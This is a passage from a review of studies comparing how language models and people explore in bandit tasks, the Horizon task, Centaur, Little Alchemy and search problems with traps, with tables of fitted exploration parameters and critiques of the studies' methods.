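| Qwen3-8B | Thinking off | −0.71 | 0.12 | −0.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking on | 2.48 | 0.51 | 7.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | NeuReasoner | 4.37 | 1.36 | −2.19 |
| Qwen3-14B | Thinking off | 2.16 | 0.12 | 3.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | Thinking on | 1.84 | 0.67 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | NeuReasoner | 1.72 | 2.67 | 4.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking off | 1.97 | −1.13 | −1.45 |
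| Qwen3-32B | Thinking on | −0.36 | 3.18 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | NeuReasoner | 3.26 | −0.61 | 1.28 |

Turning thinking on raised the directed exploration score at all three sizes. If thinking had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all three would rise one time in eight. The random exploration scores show no clear pattern. They vary about as much as expected from so few games and a scale that magnifies small changes in models that choose consistently.

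If the average person's w₃ is about −0.125, for example, the score of 7.66 requires a w₃ of about −0.96. Since w₃ can't be lower than −1/σ₁, the noise in short games would have to be about 1 point or less. The most "random" model in the table would then have been almost perfectly greedy when it had only one choice to make.

Javadov and colleagues report a standard error of zero for the Horizon task because each score comes from a single regression. But a coefficient from a single regression still has a standard error. With the standard errors estimated above for 100 games, most of the differences in the table would be too small to distinguish from chance.

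Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B both scored exactly 0.12 with thinking off. Qwen3-8B also scored 0.12 with two other methods, taking a majority vote over repeated answers and asking the model to reconsider its answer. Javadov and colleagues describe the scores from these two methods as zero directed exploration. Probably the raw coefficient was zero each time and the random agent's coefficient was not exactly zero, so a raw zero did not score as zero on the scale.

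The performance scores are also odd. With the 2014 payoffs, a player who always knew the better machine would score about 1.6, yet seven of the nine scores are higher. The benchmark may use different payoffs or a different human baseline. Luck also adds some error, because average earnings depend on how high the machines' payoffs happen to be. Over 100 games, that would typically move the score by almost 0.4, too little to explain a score of 4.37. Using regret instead of earnings would remove most of this error.

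Qwen3-32B with thinking on did worse than a random agent in the Horizon task, which is especially puzzling because it solved 63% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition. A model that can do this should be able to compare two averages, so the low score may come from a problem with the prompt or with how the benchmark read the answers. If so, the model's directed exploration score of 3.18, the highest in the table, is unreliable too.

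Javadov and colleagues write that a strong tendency to exploit left directed exploration below random in every condition at 32B. But the score with thinking on was 3.18, which is above random. A tendency to exploit also doesn't explain the negative scores, because a model that only exploited would not change its behavior with the horizon and should score about zero. A negative score means either that the less-known machine was less attractive, relative to noise, in long games than in short ones, or that the estimate was wrong.

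Hou used a simpler measure, the change from short to long games in how often a player chooses the less-known machine. It doesn't require estimating a slope, so it gives sensible results even for a greedy agent. Six people chose the less-known machine 10.0 percentage points more often in long games than in short ones. Hou gave eight models the same people's histories and recorded the probability each model assigned to that machine. The models' changes ranged from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 2.6, and all eight were significantly smaller than the human change.

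An ideal player's share would rise by about 7 points with the 2014 payoffs, so the models' changes were small even by that standard. Most of these models were small, and they answered without writing out their reasoning. Hou scored these probabilities as predictions of what people would choose, so they don't directly measure how the models themselves would explore.

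## Centaur and other networks built to behave like participants

Some researchers have tried to build networks that choose as people do, unlike GPT-3 and the models in CogBench, which were not built to imitate participants in the Horizon task. Some of them have trained a network to earn points while limiting its complexity, and others have trained one on records of people's choices.

### Networks with a limited description length

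Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that people explore as well as they can with limited mental resources. They tested this idea with small recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one choice to the next. After each choice, the network receives the payoff, updates its memory and gives a probability of choosing each machine next. Training adjusts the network's connection weights over 32 million games to increase its reward. The weights then stay fixed, and the network learns within a new game only by updating its memory. With no limit on complexity, this training approaches the ideal player's strategy.

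The limit applies to the network's description length, which is the amount of information needed to write down its weights. The network stores each weight as a bell curve, so it can specify some weights precisely and leave others vague. Training maximises reward subject to

KL(q‖p) ≤ C

where q is the set of curves the network has learned, p is a set fixed in advance, and C is the limit. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much information it takes to get from p to q. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose, more simply than in the paper, that p gives every weight a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A weight that keeps these values costs nothing. Moving its mean to 1 and narrowing its standard deviation to 0.5 costs 0.8 nats, and narrowing it to 0.1 costs 2.3. A network with a low limit can afford few precise weights, so it has to rely on simple calculations.

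Binz and Schulz trained networks on the Horizon task with limits from 100 to 10,000 nats, using the payoffs of the 2014 experiment. An extra input indicated whether the game was short or long. The networks chose the less-known machine more often in long games (F(1,194) = 56.50, p < 0.001). They also chose the machine with the lower average more often in long equal games, but this effect was much smaller (F(1,194) = 6.80, p = 0.01).

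Raising the limit on description length strengthened the horizon's effect on directed exploration (F(1,194) = 17.48, p < 0.001) but not on random exploration (F(1,194) = 0.02, p = 0.89). Somerville and colleagues had found the same pattern in people, whose directed exploration emerged during adolescence while random exploration stayed level. Binz and Schulz therefore suggest that increasing the description length resembles cognitive development.

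The resemblance is only partial. Description length affected directed exploration about half as much as age did. Binz and Schulz thought people might expect noisier payoffs than the task has, which would make exploring more worthwhile, but training the networks on payoffs with 50% more noise only narrowed the gap. People also chose the worse machine more often overall than the networks did. Somerville and colleagues had traced part of the age difference to adolescents' preference for immediate reward, which a limit on description length does not represent.

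Changing a single limit altered one score but not the other. This illustrates how brain stimulation could lower only directed exploration even if both strategies depend on the same system.

### A language model trained on human choices

Centaur learns from people's choices instead of from reward. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They assembled a dataset, Psych-101, of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. They then fine-tuned Llama (trained it further) to give a higher probability to the choices people had made. They left the original weights unchanged and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

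Psych-101 includes five Horizon task datasets, according to the supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They cover 78 people from the study of adolescents by Somerville and colleagues, 36 from the study of psychotic illness, and probably the 2014 experiment. The Psych-101 text explains the task better than the casino prompt did for GPT-3, because it gives the length of each game and makes clear that the first four choices were instructed. But a reader could take the statement that each machine "tends to pay out about the same amount of points on average" to mean that the two machines are equally good.

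Centaur was trained on the choices of people who had played this task, so a horizon effect in its own choices would be weaker evidence about why people explore than the same effect in Binz and Schulz's small networks. Those networks were trained without any human choices and came to explore because exploring earned points.

### How well Centaur predicts choices

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They scored each model by the average of −log(probability given to the participant's actual choice), so lower scores are better. Across all the experiments, Centaur scored 0.44 and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. Specialised psychological models averaged 0.56 on the experiments for which the researchers had one.

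*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists separate scores for each task. The table shows the scores for the Horizon task and for Dubois and Hauser's three-option apple task, which was not in the training data. Each percentage is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigned to the choices people made.

| Task | Centaur | Llama | Simple learning model | Guessing |
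|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon task | 0.40 (67%) | 0.52 (59%) | 0.36 (70%) | 0.69 (50%) |
| Three-option apple task | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) | 1.10 (33%) |

On the Horizon task, the simple learning model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. Both versions of the paper say that Centaur beat the specialised models in every experiment except one, but the table in the earlier version shows two exceptions, the Horizon task and a test of grammar.

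On the apple task, the simple model did little better than guessing. The comparison put it at a disadvantage because the researchers used settings fitted to the Horizon task, where payoffs run from 1 to 100, while apple sizes run from 2 to 10. A player with a decision noise of 5 points would choose a machine with a 10-point lead 88% of the time, but a tree whose apples are 2 centimetres larger only 60% of the time. The model's poor score may therefore reflect the change of scale more than exploration.

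The simple model's success on the Horizon task is more revealing, because the model doesn't use the horizon. It moves its estimate of a machine's payoff towards each new payoff, and adds terms for the last choice and for how often the player has chosen each machine. Given the same four forced trials, it makes the same prediction for the first free choice whether the player has one free choice left or six.

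A model can predict people well on this task without capturing the horizon effect, which the task was designed to measure. Suppose people choose a machine with an 8-point lead 88% of the time in short games and 73% in long ones. A model that predicts 81% for both misses the horizon effect entirely, but its score is only about 0.02 worse on those choices. First free choices make up two in seven of all free choices, so if the model predicted the later choices equally well, its average over a whole experiment would be about 0.005 worse. By comparison, the gap between Centaur and Llama was 0.12.

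### Predicting one choice and generating a whole game

When a model predicts behaviour, it uses the record of everything a real person has done so far to give a probability for that person's next choice. The person's actual choice then goes into the record, so a bad prediction does not affect the next one. When a model generates behaviour, the record consists of its own choices and their payoffs, so any error can affect everything that follows.

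*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a model that usually repeats the last choice, regardless of reward. In the example, one machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap after 50 trials. A person might choose the first machine for 55 trials, notice the change and choose the second for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts a repeat would get 98 of the last 99 choices right, missing only the switch.

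If that model plays alone, it picks a machine at random and stays with it. Half of its runs start on the worse machine, and none of them responds to the swap. It wins half the time on average, compared with 77% for the imaginary person. The model predicted well only because the person had already done the learning, and the model could use each of the person's choices to predict the next.

Namazova and colleagues ran this task on Centaur, using a simple learning model in place of human participants. Centaur predicted the learning model's choices better than Llama did, but adapted less well to the swap when it played alone. In some runs, it chose the first machine every time, even after that machine became the worse one. Llama's own play looked more like the learning model's.

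Centaur may have this problem partly because it predicts people's choices well. Each transcript in Psych-101 covers a person's whole session, so Centaur can use the person's earlier habits to predict later choices. When Centaur plays alone and happens to choose the same option a few times, its choices could resemble those of someone who never switches, and it would then keep choosing that option. Namazova and colleagues did not test this explanation.

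### Does Centaur respond to the horizon?

Binz and colleagues had already let Centaur play the Horizon task by itself. It averaged 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people, and an equivalence test found that the two averages differed by less than 3 points (p = 0.02). That margin is too wide to show much, because a player who chose at random would average 50 points with the payoffs of the 2014 experiment, which is also within 3 points of the human average.

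The paper also reports that Centaur's directed exploration was similar to people's, based on a plot of an information bonus for each person and each simulated run. This is more relevant than the points, but without a comparison between short and long games, a similar bonus could reflect a preference for the less-known machine regardless of game length. The paper makes no claim about random exploration in these simulations.

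Namazova and colleagues used data from the 31 participants in the 2014 experiment. To test prediction, they fitted a simple learning model to 25 participants and compared it with Centaur on the other six, scoring only the free choices. The two models predicted these choices about equally well. The learning model had no information about the horizon either. If the 2014 data were in Psych-101, Centaur had probably trained on data from most of the six test participants, which would have given it an advantage.

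To test generation, Centaur played the games that each of the 31 people had faced. It played at a temperature of 1, so it chose each machine with the probability it had assigned to that machine. A temperature of zero could have hidden a response to the horizon.

Namazova and colleagues measured the rate of optimal choices, which is the share of choices that went to the machine with the higher true average. People make fewer optimal choices at the start of a long game than in a short one, and more as the long game goes on. Centaur did not reproduce the difference between short and long games, and its rate of optimal choices did not rise as people's did. The researchers conclude that Centaur is not yet a reliable substitute for human participants.

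The rate of optimal choices is a poor measure of directed exploration, which the information bonus represents. The bonus draws a player to the less-known machine whether that machine is better or worse, so many of its effects on the rate cancel out. With the 2014 payoffs, raising the bonus from 0 to 8 points while keeping the noise at 4 would lower the rate on the first free choice by only about 2 percentage points, averaged over equal and unequal games. Raising the noise from 4 to 8 with no bonus would lower it by about 6 percentage points.

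The two papers could therefore both be right. Centaur might seek information about as much as people do but lack the extra variability that people show in long games. Its rate of optimal choices would then hardly depend on the horizon. The higher average score that Binz and colleagues found would fit this, since noise is the main thing that lowers people's scores. But the two groups may also have run Centaur differently, and the Nature paper does not give the temperature for its simulations. Fitting the 2014 model to Centaur's first free choices, separately for short and long games, would show which kind of exploration is missing.

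Namazova and colleagues thank Marcel Binz, who led the Centaur project, for feedback on using and evaluating the model, but this does not mean he accepts their conclusions. When the Nature paper appeared, Binz told Whalen of the news site The Debrief that Centaur "needs to be externally validated by the research community".

The seriousness of this failure depends on how Centaur is used. Binz and colleagues suggest that researchers could try out experiments on Centaur before recruiting people, for example to find the design with the largest effect. A researcher who planned a Horizon task experiment this way, and measured optimal choices as Namazova and colleagues did, might wrongly conclude that the horizon doesn't affect people's choices.

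A theory of exploration has to explain people's choices as well as predict them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) credits Centaur's developers with putting data from many experiments into a common format, but questions whether predicting behaviour amounts to explaining it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly disputes the inference that a model shares people's mental processes because it matches their behaviour, and argues that researchers need to examine the training data before interpreting a fine-tuned model's results. Even if a later version of Centaur showed the human horizon effect, it might be copying a pattern from the five sets of Horizon task data it had trained on. Testing it on horizons that none of those experiments used would help to show whether it was copying or responding more generally to the number of choices left.

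## Thinking models and larger exploration problems

GPT-3 and the models in CogBench had to name a machine immediately. Thinking models can first compare the averages, count how often each machine has come up and consider how many choices remain. Javadov and colleagues found higher directed exploration scores when they turned thinking on in Qwen3, but each score came from only about 100 games. Larger studies have since tested thinking models on other bandit tasks, and on problems where the player must discover the options, avoid traps or plan several steps ahead.

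### Two bandits with thinking on and off

The most detailed comparison is *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on two tasks. The first was a version of Gershman's two-armed bandit, in which both machines have variable payoffs, with 10 rounds per game. The second was the drifting four-armed bandit, with 300 rounds per game. The human data came from earlier studies, with 45 people on the two-armed task and 31 on the four-armed one.

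The researchers varied thinking in two ways. With older models, they either asked for a number without an explanation or prompted the model to "think out loud". With newer ones, they changed the built-in thinking setting, from low to high for o3-mini and from off to on for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 always thinks, so they could not test it without thinking.

They fitted the drifting-bandit model described earlier, in which φ is the weight on uncertainty, and added a bonus ρ for the machine the player chose last. The table gives φ, the decision noise σ in points (calculated here from the paper's inverse measure) and the total regret per game.

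| Player | Two-armed: φ | Two-armed: σ | Two-armed: regret | Four-armed: φ | Four-armed: σ | Four-armed: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.08 | 2.3 | 11.3 | 0.88 | 6.0 | 1,509 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.26 | 4.9 | 13.5 | −7.98 | 10.6 | 3,599 |
| GPT-4o mini, thinking aloud | 0.11 | 3.4 | 12.7 | −10.46 | 22.7 | 2,473 |
| o3-mini, low thinking | 1.20 | 2.6 | 11.9 | −6.56 | 13.7 | 3,064 |
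| o3-mini, high thinking | 2.56 | 2.4 | 14.1 | −4.19 | 9.7 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.11 | 3.8 | 11.0 | −6.06 | 12.2 | 3,686 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking aloud | 1.67 | 3.4 | 15.7 | −2.76 | 10.4 | 1,504 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 0.36 | 6.6 | 19.7 | −4.19 | 10.0 | 2,551 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 1.10 | 2.2 | 15.7 | −2.93 | 9.2 | 1,551 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 | 3.8 | 10.9 | −4.42 | 7.3 | 3,089 |
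| DeepSeek-V3, thinking aloud | 2.55 | 3.1 | 16.6 | −3.46 | 10.9 | 1,678 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.61 | 1.7 | 14.0 | −2.46 | 7.4 | 1,532 |

In the two-armed game, more thinking raised φ and lowered the noise in all five comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up close to people on both measures. Most of the other models that thought at length exceeded the human level of φ, but GPT-4o mini stayed well below it.

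These weights matter most on the second round. After one play of a machine, the uncertainty about it falls from 10 points to about 3, while the uncertainty about the other machine stays at 10. The average person's φ then gives the untried machine a bonus of about 7.5 points, and DeepSeek-R1's gives it about 25, so DeepSeek-R1 would almost always try both machines. Later differences in uncertainty are much smaller, so φ may largely reflect the second-round choice.

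Exploring more did not help in such a short game. Regret rose with thinking in three of the five comparisons, by 2.2 points for o3-mini, 4.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 5.6 for DeepSeek-V3, and each increase was at least three times its standard error. This is because a player who tries both machines has to play the worse one at least once. The two machines' averages differ by a mean of 11.3 points, so always trying both gives an expected regret of about 11.3 points, even if the player makes no mistakes afterwards. If one play revealed a machine's average exactly, it would be better not to try the second machine whenever the first averaged more than about 9 points. That rule would lower the expected regret to about 9.3.

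Neither task compares two horizons, so φ may partly reflect a preference for unfamiliar options. But Zhang and colleagues also ran the two-armed task for 300 rounds, and comparing the second choice in those games and in ten-round games would test the effect of horizon.

The prompts also began by telling the model that it was "a real human agent", so the scores may partly reflect the model's prediction of how a person would play. "Human level" refers only to an average, and repeated runs of one model do not reproduce the variety in a group of people. The standard deviation of φ was 0.85 across people but 0.12 across runs of o3-mini with high thinking.

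### Why the drifting bandit is harder to interpret

In the four-armed task, φ was negative for every model and positive for people. Thinking raised φ in four of the five comparisons but never above zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even thinking models fail to explore effectively when payoffs change.

The regret figures don't fit this conclusion well. Gemini 2.0 Flash thinking aloud, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on, and DeepSeek-R1 all had about the same regret as people. With only 15 games per model version, differences of a few hundred points could be due to chance, but the improvement from thinking was much larger. For example, thinking aloud cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's regret by more than half.

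The value of φ can be misleading. The researchers fitted the same model to an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which adds a bonus for machines it has played less. Its φ was −9.98 in the four-armed task, lower than that of almost every language model. This is probably because the algorithm and the fitted model measure uncertainty differently. The algorithm's bonus depends on how many times it has played a machine, as if the averages never changed. In the fitted model, uncertainty also grows with the time since the last play. An algorithm that stops checking a machine because it already has plenty of old observations will therefore seem to avoid uncertain machines.

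A language model that believed the averages were fixed would get a negative φ for the same reason. The prompt made this belief more likely because it described the machines in both tasks as giving "uncertain rewards over time" and did not mention that the averages drift in one of them. The models could learn about the drift only from the payoffs. A low φ may therefore come from a wrong belief about the machines, a lack of interest in information, or both. Repeating the task with the drift explained would help distinguish these causes.

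Another check produced an error in the opposite direction. An epsilon-greedy agent that chose at random 90% of the time had a φ of 27 in the 300-round version of the two-armed task, although it takes no account of uncertainty. By the end of a game that long, the agent has played both machines so often that their uncertainties differ by only about 0.03 points. Even a weight of 27 then adds less than a point to a machine's value, which has almost no effect on the choices of an agent this random. A large φ is therefore not enough to show that an agent takes uncertainty into account.

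The human estimate of φ also depends heavily on whether the fitted model includes a repetition bonus (ρ) for the machine just chosen. People's ρ was 5.5 points, and without this term their φ fell from 0.88 to 0.16. Witte and colleagues found a negative φ in people on a similar task. The AI models' φ stayed well below zero with or without the repetition term, so the difference between people and AI models is probably real, but "human-level directed exploration" has no settled value in this task.

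### Gathering evidence and using it

A bandit player gathers information and earns reward with the same choices. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated gathering information from earning reward. Their game has four buttons that each show red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses, which earn nothing, and then must name the biased button. On each round, up to three buttons are unavailable.

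If the player presses A and sees red, the probability that A is the biased button rises from 25% to 37.5%. With one press left, pressing A again gives a 44% chance of naming the right button at the end, compared with 37.5% for pressing B. Green is much stronger evidence than red because the biased button rarely shows it. A green on the first press would have cut A's probability to about 6%.

The best policy in this game is always to press the available button most likely to be the biased one. In the Horizon task, by contrast, the less-known machine is usually more informative. A player with a fixed preference for less-known options would do badly in the button game, so sampling well is not the same as having a large information bonus.

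The ideal player names the right button 67.8% of the time, averaged over all game lengths. Guiomar and colleagues split each player's shortfall from this rate into a loss from sampling and a loss from inference. The loss from sampling is the difference between 67.8% and how often the best possible answer would have been right, given the evidence the player had gathered. The loss from inference is the further drop to the player's actual success rate.

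The 46 people who completed all 100 games were right roughly 61% of the time, similar to the best language model, GPT-5 mini. They lost 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference. On average, models with extended reasoning instead lost more through sampling (5.1 points) than through inference (2.9 points).

Eight models played with both low and high reasoning effort. Extended reasoning reduced their inference losses by 10.9 points but their sampling losses by only 3.0 (95% interval for the difference, 3.5 to 12.4). One reason is that inference had more room to improve. The averages imply that inference losses fell from about 13.8 points to 2.9 and sampling losses from about 8.1 to 5.1. But inference losses also fell more in proportion, by about 79% compared with 37%.

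A lack of reasoning did not cause the models' sampling losses. One open model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning on the sampling rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final answer. Pressing unavailable buttons, which the human version of the task did not allow, was not the main cause either. When the researchers excluded games with such errors, reasoning still reduced inference losses by 10.4 points and sampling losses by 3.9.

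Centaur performed near chance and no better than comparable Llama models. Learning to predict people's choices evidently did not teach it to gather evidence in a new game as skillfully as people do.

A similar contrast appears in a more realistic task. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a limited budget to observe data or run experiments and asked them to find which variables directly affect an outcome. If X affects Z and Z affects the outcome, changing X will change the outcome even though X has no direct effect on it. The agent can detect this with a controlled experiment that changes X while holding Z fixed.

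Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the right variables in 14 of 15 problems when given data from controlled experiments, but in only 9 when given as much data from uncontrolled ones. When it had to choose its own experiments, it usually ran no controlled ones. Increasing the budget 125-fold raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, mainly because it tested more variables.

Across thirteen models, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of the classified errors in the linear problems to poor experimental design. That figure may overstate the models' difficulty with gathering evidence. In 80% of the linear cases they checked, the agent had already observed enough data to identify the direct causes by statistical adjustment but had not done the calculation. Some errors counted as poor design were therefore also failures to use the available evidence.

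OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, ran controlled experiments without being told to and solved all 15 problems in a common set. The two other models that ran controlled experiments unprompted solved 60% and 53%. Difficulty with choosing experiments is therefore not a fixed limit of language models, though 15 problems are too few to show how reliable GPT-6 Astra would be on harder ones.

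### Traps in a large search space

Greedy play works well in the Horizon task, but in *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built three search problems in which following early success leads to a poor result. The score is the best result found within a fixed number of queries, so a bad query does no harm beyond using up one of them.

In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve by querying the curve's height at positions it chooses. The curve has seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high. A model that finds a low hill can waste its remaining queries looking for that hill's top.

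TreeSearch is a network of 772 branching points, each with a hidden reward. The model can query only points next to those it has already visited. Some branches start well but barely improve. Others start low and rise steadily to the best rewards, so the model has to continue along a branch that looks worse at first to find them.

MaxSatSearch has 15 true-or-false settings and 120 hidden conditions. Eighty of the conditions are identical and require the same four settings to be correct at once. Getting three of the four right gives no sign of progress. A guess that doesn't meet these conditions cannot score above 0.33. A random guess meets them one time in 16, so 24 random guesses have a 79% chance of meeting them at least once, but a model that changes one setting at a time may never do so.

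The researchers compared the models with simple programs that explore first and then refine. For HillSearch, the program spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and uses the rest near the highest point it has found. The table shows average scores with 48 queries, out of a maximum of 1. The number after each arrow is the score from splitting the queries among four separate runs of 12 and keeping the best result.

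| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.76 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 → 0.91 | 0.64 → 0.91 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 → 0.79 | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.66 → 0.71 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.31 → 0.74 | 0.69 → 0.96 | 0.62 → 0.72 |
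| GPT-5 nano, medium reasoning | 0.48 → 0.96 | 0.68 → 0.95 | 0.54 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 0.59 → 0.72 | 0.68 → 0.93 | 0.48 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.94 | 0.54 → 0.64 |

In a single run, every model scored below the simple program on every problem. More reasoning raised the score in three of the nine comparisons and lowered it in six. The benefits of thinking in bandit tasks may therefore not carry over to other kinds of exploration, although the models here were small and the researchers ran GPT-5 itself only with minimal reasoning.

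The gains from splitting the queries are good evidence that the models explored too little. In principle, a player can make the same queries in one long run as in four short ones, so splitting can't improve on a perfect strategy. It helps a player who gets stuck, because each fresh start is another chance to avoid the trap. For example, if a model succeeds in 30% of 48-query runs and 20% of 12-query runs, at least one of four independent 12-query runs will succeed 59% of the time.

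Replacing the growing record with regular summaries also helped. With six summaries, Qwen2.5-7B's score on HillSearch rose from 0.33 to 0.62. But these summaries noted the unexplored parts of the range and included a question about whether the model was stuck, so part of the gain may have come from the hints.

The comparison with the simple programs is somewhat unfair because JafariRaviz and colleagues designed the programs for these problems and knew where the traps were. The study also doesn't compare the models with people, who might fall into the same traps. The results therefore show that the models explored poorly by a reasonable standard, but not that they explored less than people would.

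### Options the player has to discover

Both machines in the Horizon task are on the screen from the start. Scientists and inventors, however, often do not know what their options are, and one discovery can make many others possible. Robert Wilson, who led the 2014 experiment, studied this kind of problem with Pan and Xie, using the computer game *Little Alchemy 2*. Their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, compared language models with 29,493 people who had played the game.

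A player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines two elements at a time to make new ones. Water and fire make steam, for example. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work (about 1.3%), so a player who tries pairs at random soon makes little progress.

The first version of the study reported how many elements each player had found after up to 500 attempts.

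| Player | Elements found |
|---|---|
| o1 | 177 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |

OpenAI's o1, an early thinking model, found about four times as many elements as people did, while the models that answered directly found fewer than people. However, the models made all 500 attempts, and most people stopped much earlier, averaging about 159 attempts based on the published totals. The human average therefore understates what people could have found in 500 attempts, so the comparison exaggerates o1's lead and understates how far the other models fell behind people.

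Pan and colleagues distinguished between choosing an element for its uncertainty, which is high if the player has seldom used it, and choosing it for its empowerment, the number of further discoveries it is likely to lead to. Combining "human" with other elements can produce 83 new ones, while "alien" leads to only one. A player who cares about empowerment will therefore favour "human", even after using it many times.

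Most models gave almost no weight to empowerment, while o1 gave it more than people did. Raising the temperature made the other models try less-used elements more often (p < 0.001) but had no clear effect on their use of empowerment (p = 0.29). Neither of the Horizon task's scores measures anything like empowerment, so a model could have a perfect information bonus in a bandit and still keep testing unfamiliar elements that produce nothing new.

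The study's title refers to a finding about the layers through which Llama 3.1 70B processes text. Uncertainty was most strongly represented in layer 2 (a correlation of 0.73) and empowerment in layer 72 (0.55). The model's choices were easiest to predict from layer 1. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model decides before it has computed empowerment.

That is possible, but an early layer can contain information that predicts a choice before the choice is final. Disabling the unit most closely related to empowerment reduced the model's use of empowerment, which is better evidence that the unit matters. Disabling the uncertainty unit made most answers invalid, so that test provides little evidence about exploration. Strengthening or weakening the units did not improve play.

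o1's success may also depend on knowledge from training. Lists of the game's combinations are easy to find online, and general knowledge helps even a player who has never seen one. The researchers could reduce this advantage by inventing a new set of elements and rules. The version in the NeurIPS proceedings adds a DeepSeek reasoning model, which Pan and colleagues describe as repeatedly analysing combinations and past attempts. This fits the idea that thinking helps, but such a description does not show how much of the success came from exploring and how much from remembering.

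### Planning and delayed rewards

Planning matters little in the Horizon task because choosing one machine never makes the other unavailable, and every choice is rewarded immediately. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a partly hidden map, where they have to find and complete tasks. Some tasks can be completed only after others, so an agent may find a task early but have to return to it later. The map uses arbitrary symbols, so general knowledge does not help.

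Park and colleagues count a move as an error if no reasonable strategy would include it, such as repeating a loop without making progress. They call it an exploration error if the agent should have been looking for something new, and an exploitation error if it should have been going back to a task it could now complete. Some moves count as both. Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, while the logarithm of the exploitation error rate accounted for 0.6%.

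The task itself partly explains this difference, because an agent that does not find the necessary tasks cannot finish. An agent that explores very little also has few chances to make exploitation errors. The strong relationship is useful for diagnosing failures, but it does not mean that exploration matters more than exploitation in general.

Keeping track of the map was a large part of the difficulty. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 an organised record of what it had found, its success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6% and its exploration error rate fell from 0.30 to 0.05. Some apparent failures to explore were therefore failures of memory. The Horizon task avoids most of this problem by keeping every payoff in view.

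Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time but behaved differently. In the second half of the task, Gemini kept visiting unseen parts of the map on its way to the goal, while Claude tended to take known routes, even when an unseen one was just as short. This difference doesn't show up in the success rate alone, much as high earnings in CogBench were a poor measure of exploration.

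Larger tasks do not necessarily measure exploration better. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests agents on games whose rules and goals they have to discover, and compares the number of actions they need with a human baseline. That number combines the actions used to learn the rules with those used to carry out a plan, so it does not separate exploration from exploitation. Liew (2026) found in *Explore Before You Solve* that simple strategies were enough for all 25 public games, including 10 that needed only a single blind step. But random play scored zero in the same study, so the shortcuts may work only for a player who already knows which one to use. The criticism applies only to the public games, not to the 55 private ones.

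### Do scores from small bandits carry over?

Zhang and colleagues tested all eleven model versions on both bandits, so the two tasks can be roughly compared. The rank correlation between φ in the two-armed task and φ in the four-armed task, calculated from the table near the start of this section, is 0.73. Versions with a higher φ in the two-armed task also tended to have lower regret in the four-armed task (rank correlation −0.78).

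However, versions with lower regret in the two-armed task tended to have higher regret in the four-armed one (correlation −0.62). Trying every machine sacrifices a lot of reward in a ten-round game but is valuable over 300 rounds with changing payoffs. A developer who picked the model that earned the most in the smaller task would probably have picked a poor one for the larger task.

Much of the pattern in the correlations with φ may come from thinking, which raised φ in the small task and lowered regret in the large one. Among the six versions that thought aloud or used the most thinking, the correlation between φ in the small task and regret in the large one was only about −0.3, though six versions are too few to rule out a stronger relationship. The eleven versions are also not independent, because several are the same model with different settings.

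Both tasks are also bandits with visible options and immediate payoffs. To test whether the scores predict exploration more widely, researchers would need to give many models both the Horizon task and problems with hidden options, traps and delayed rewards. They would also have to account for general ability, since a more capable model may do better on all of them without being more inclined to explore. None of the studies described here does this. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads (2026)*, a study of two-armed bandits, also recommends testing models on richer tasks and on payoffs that change.

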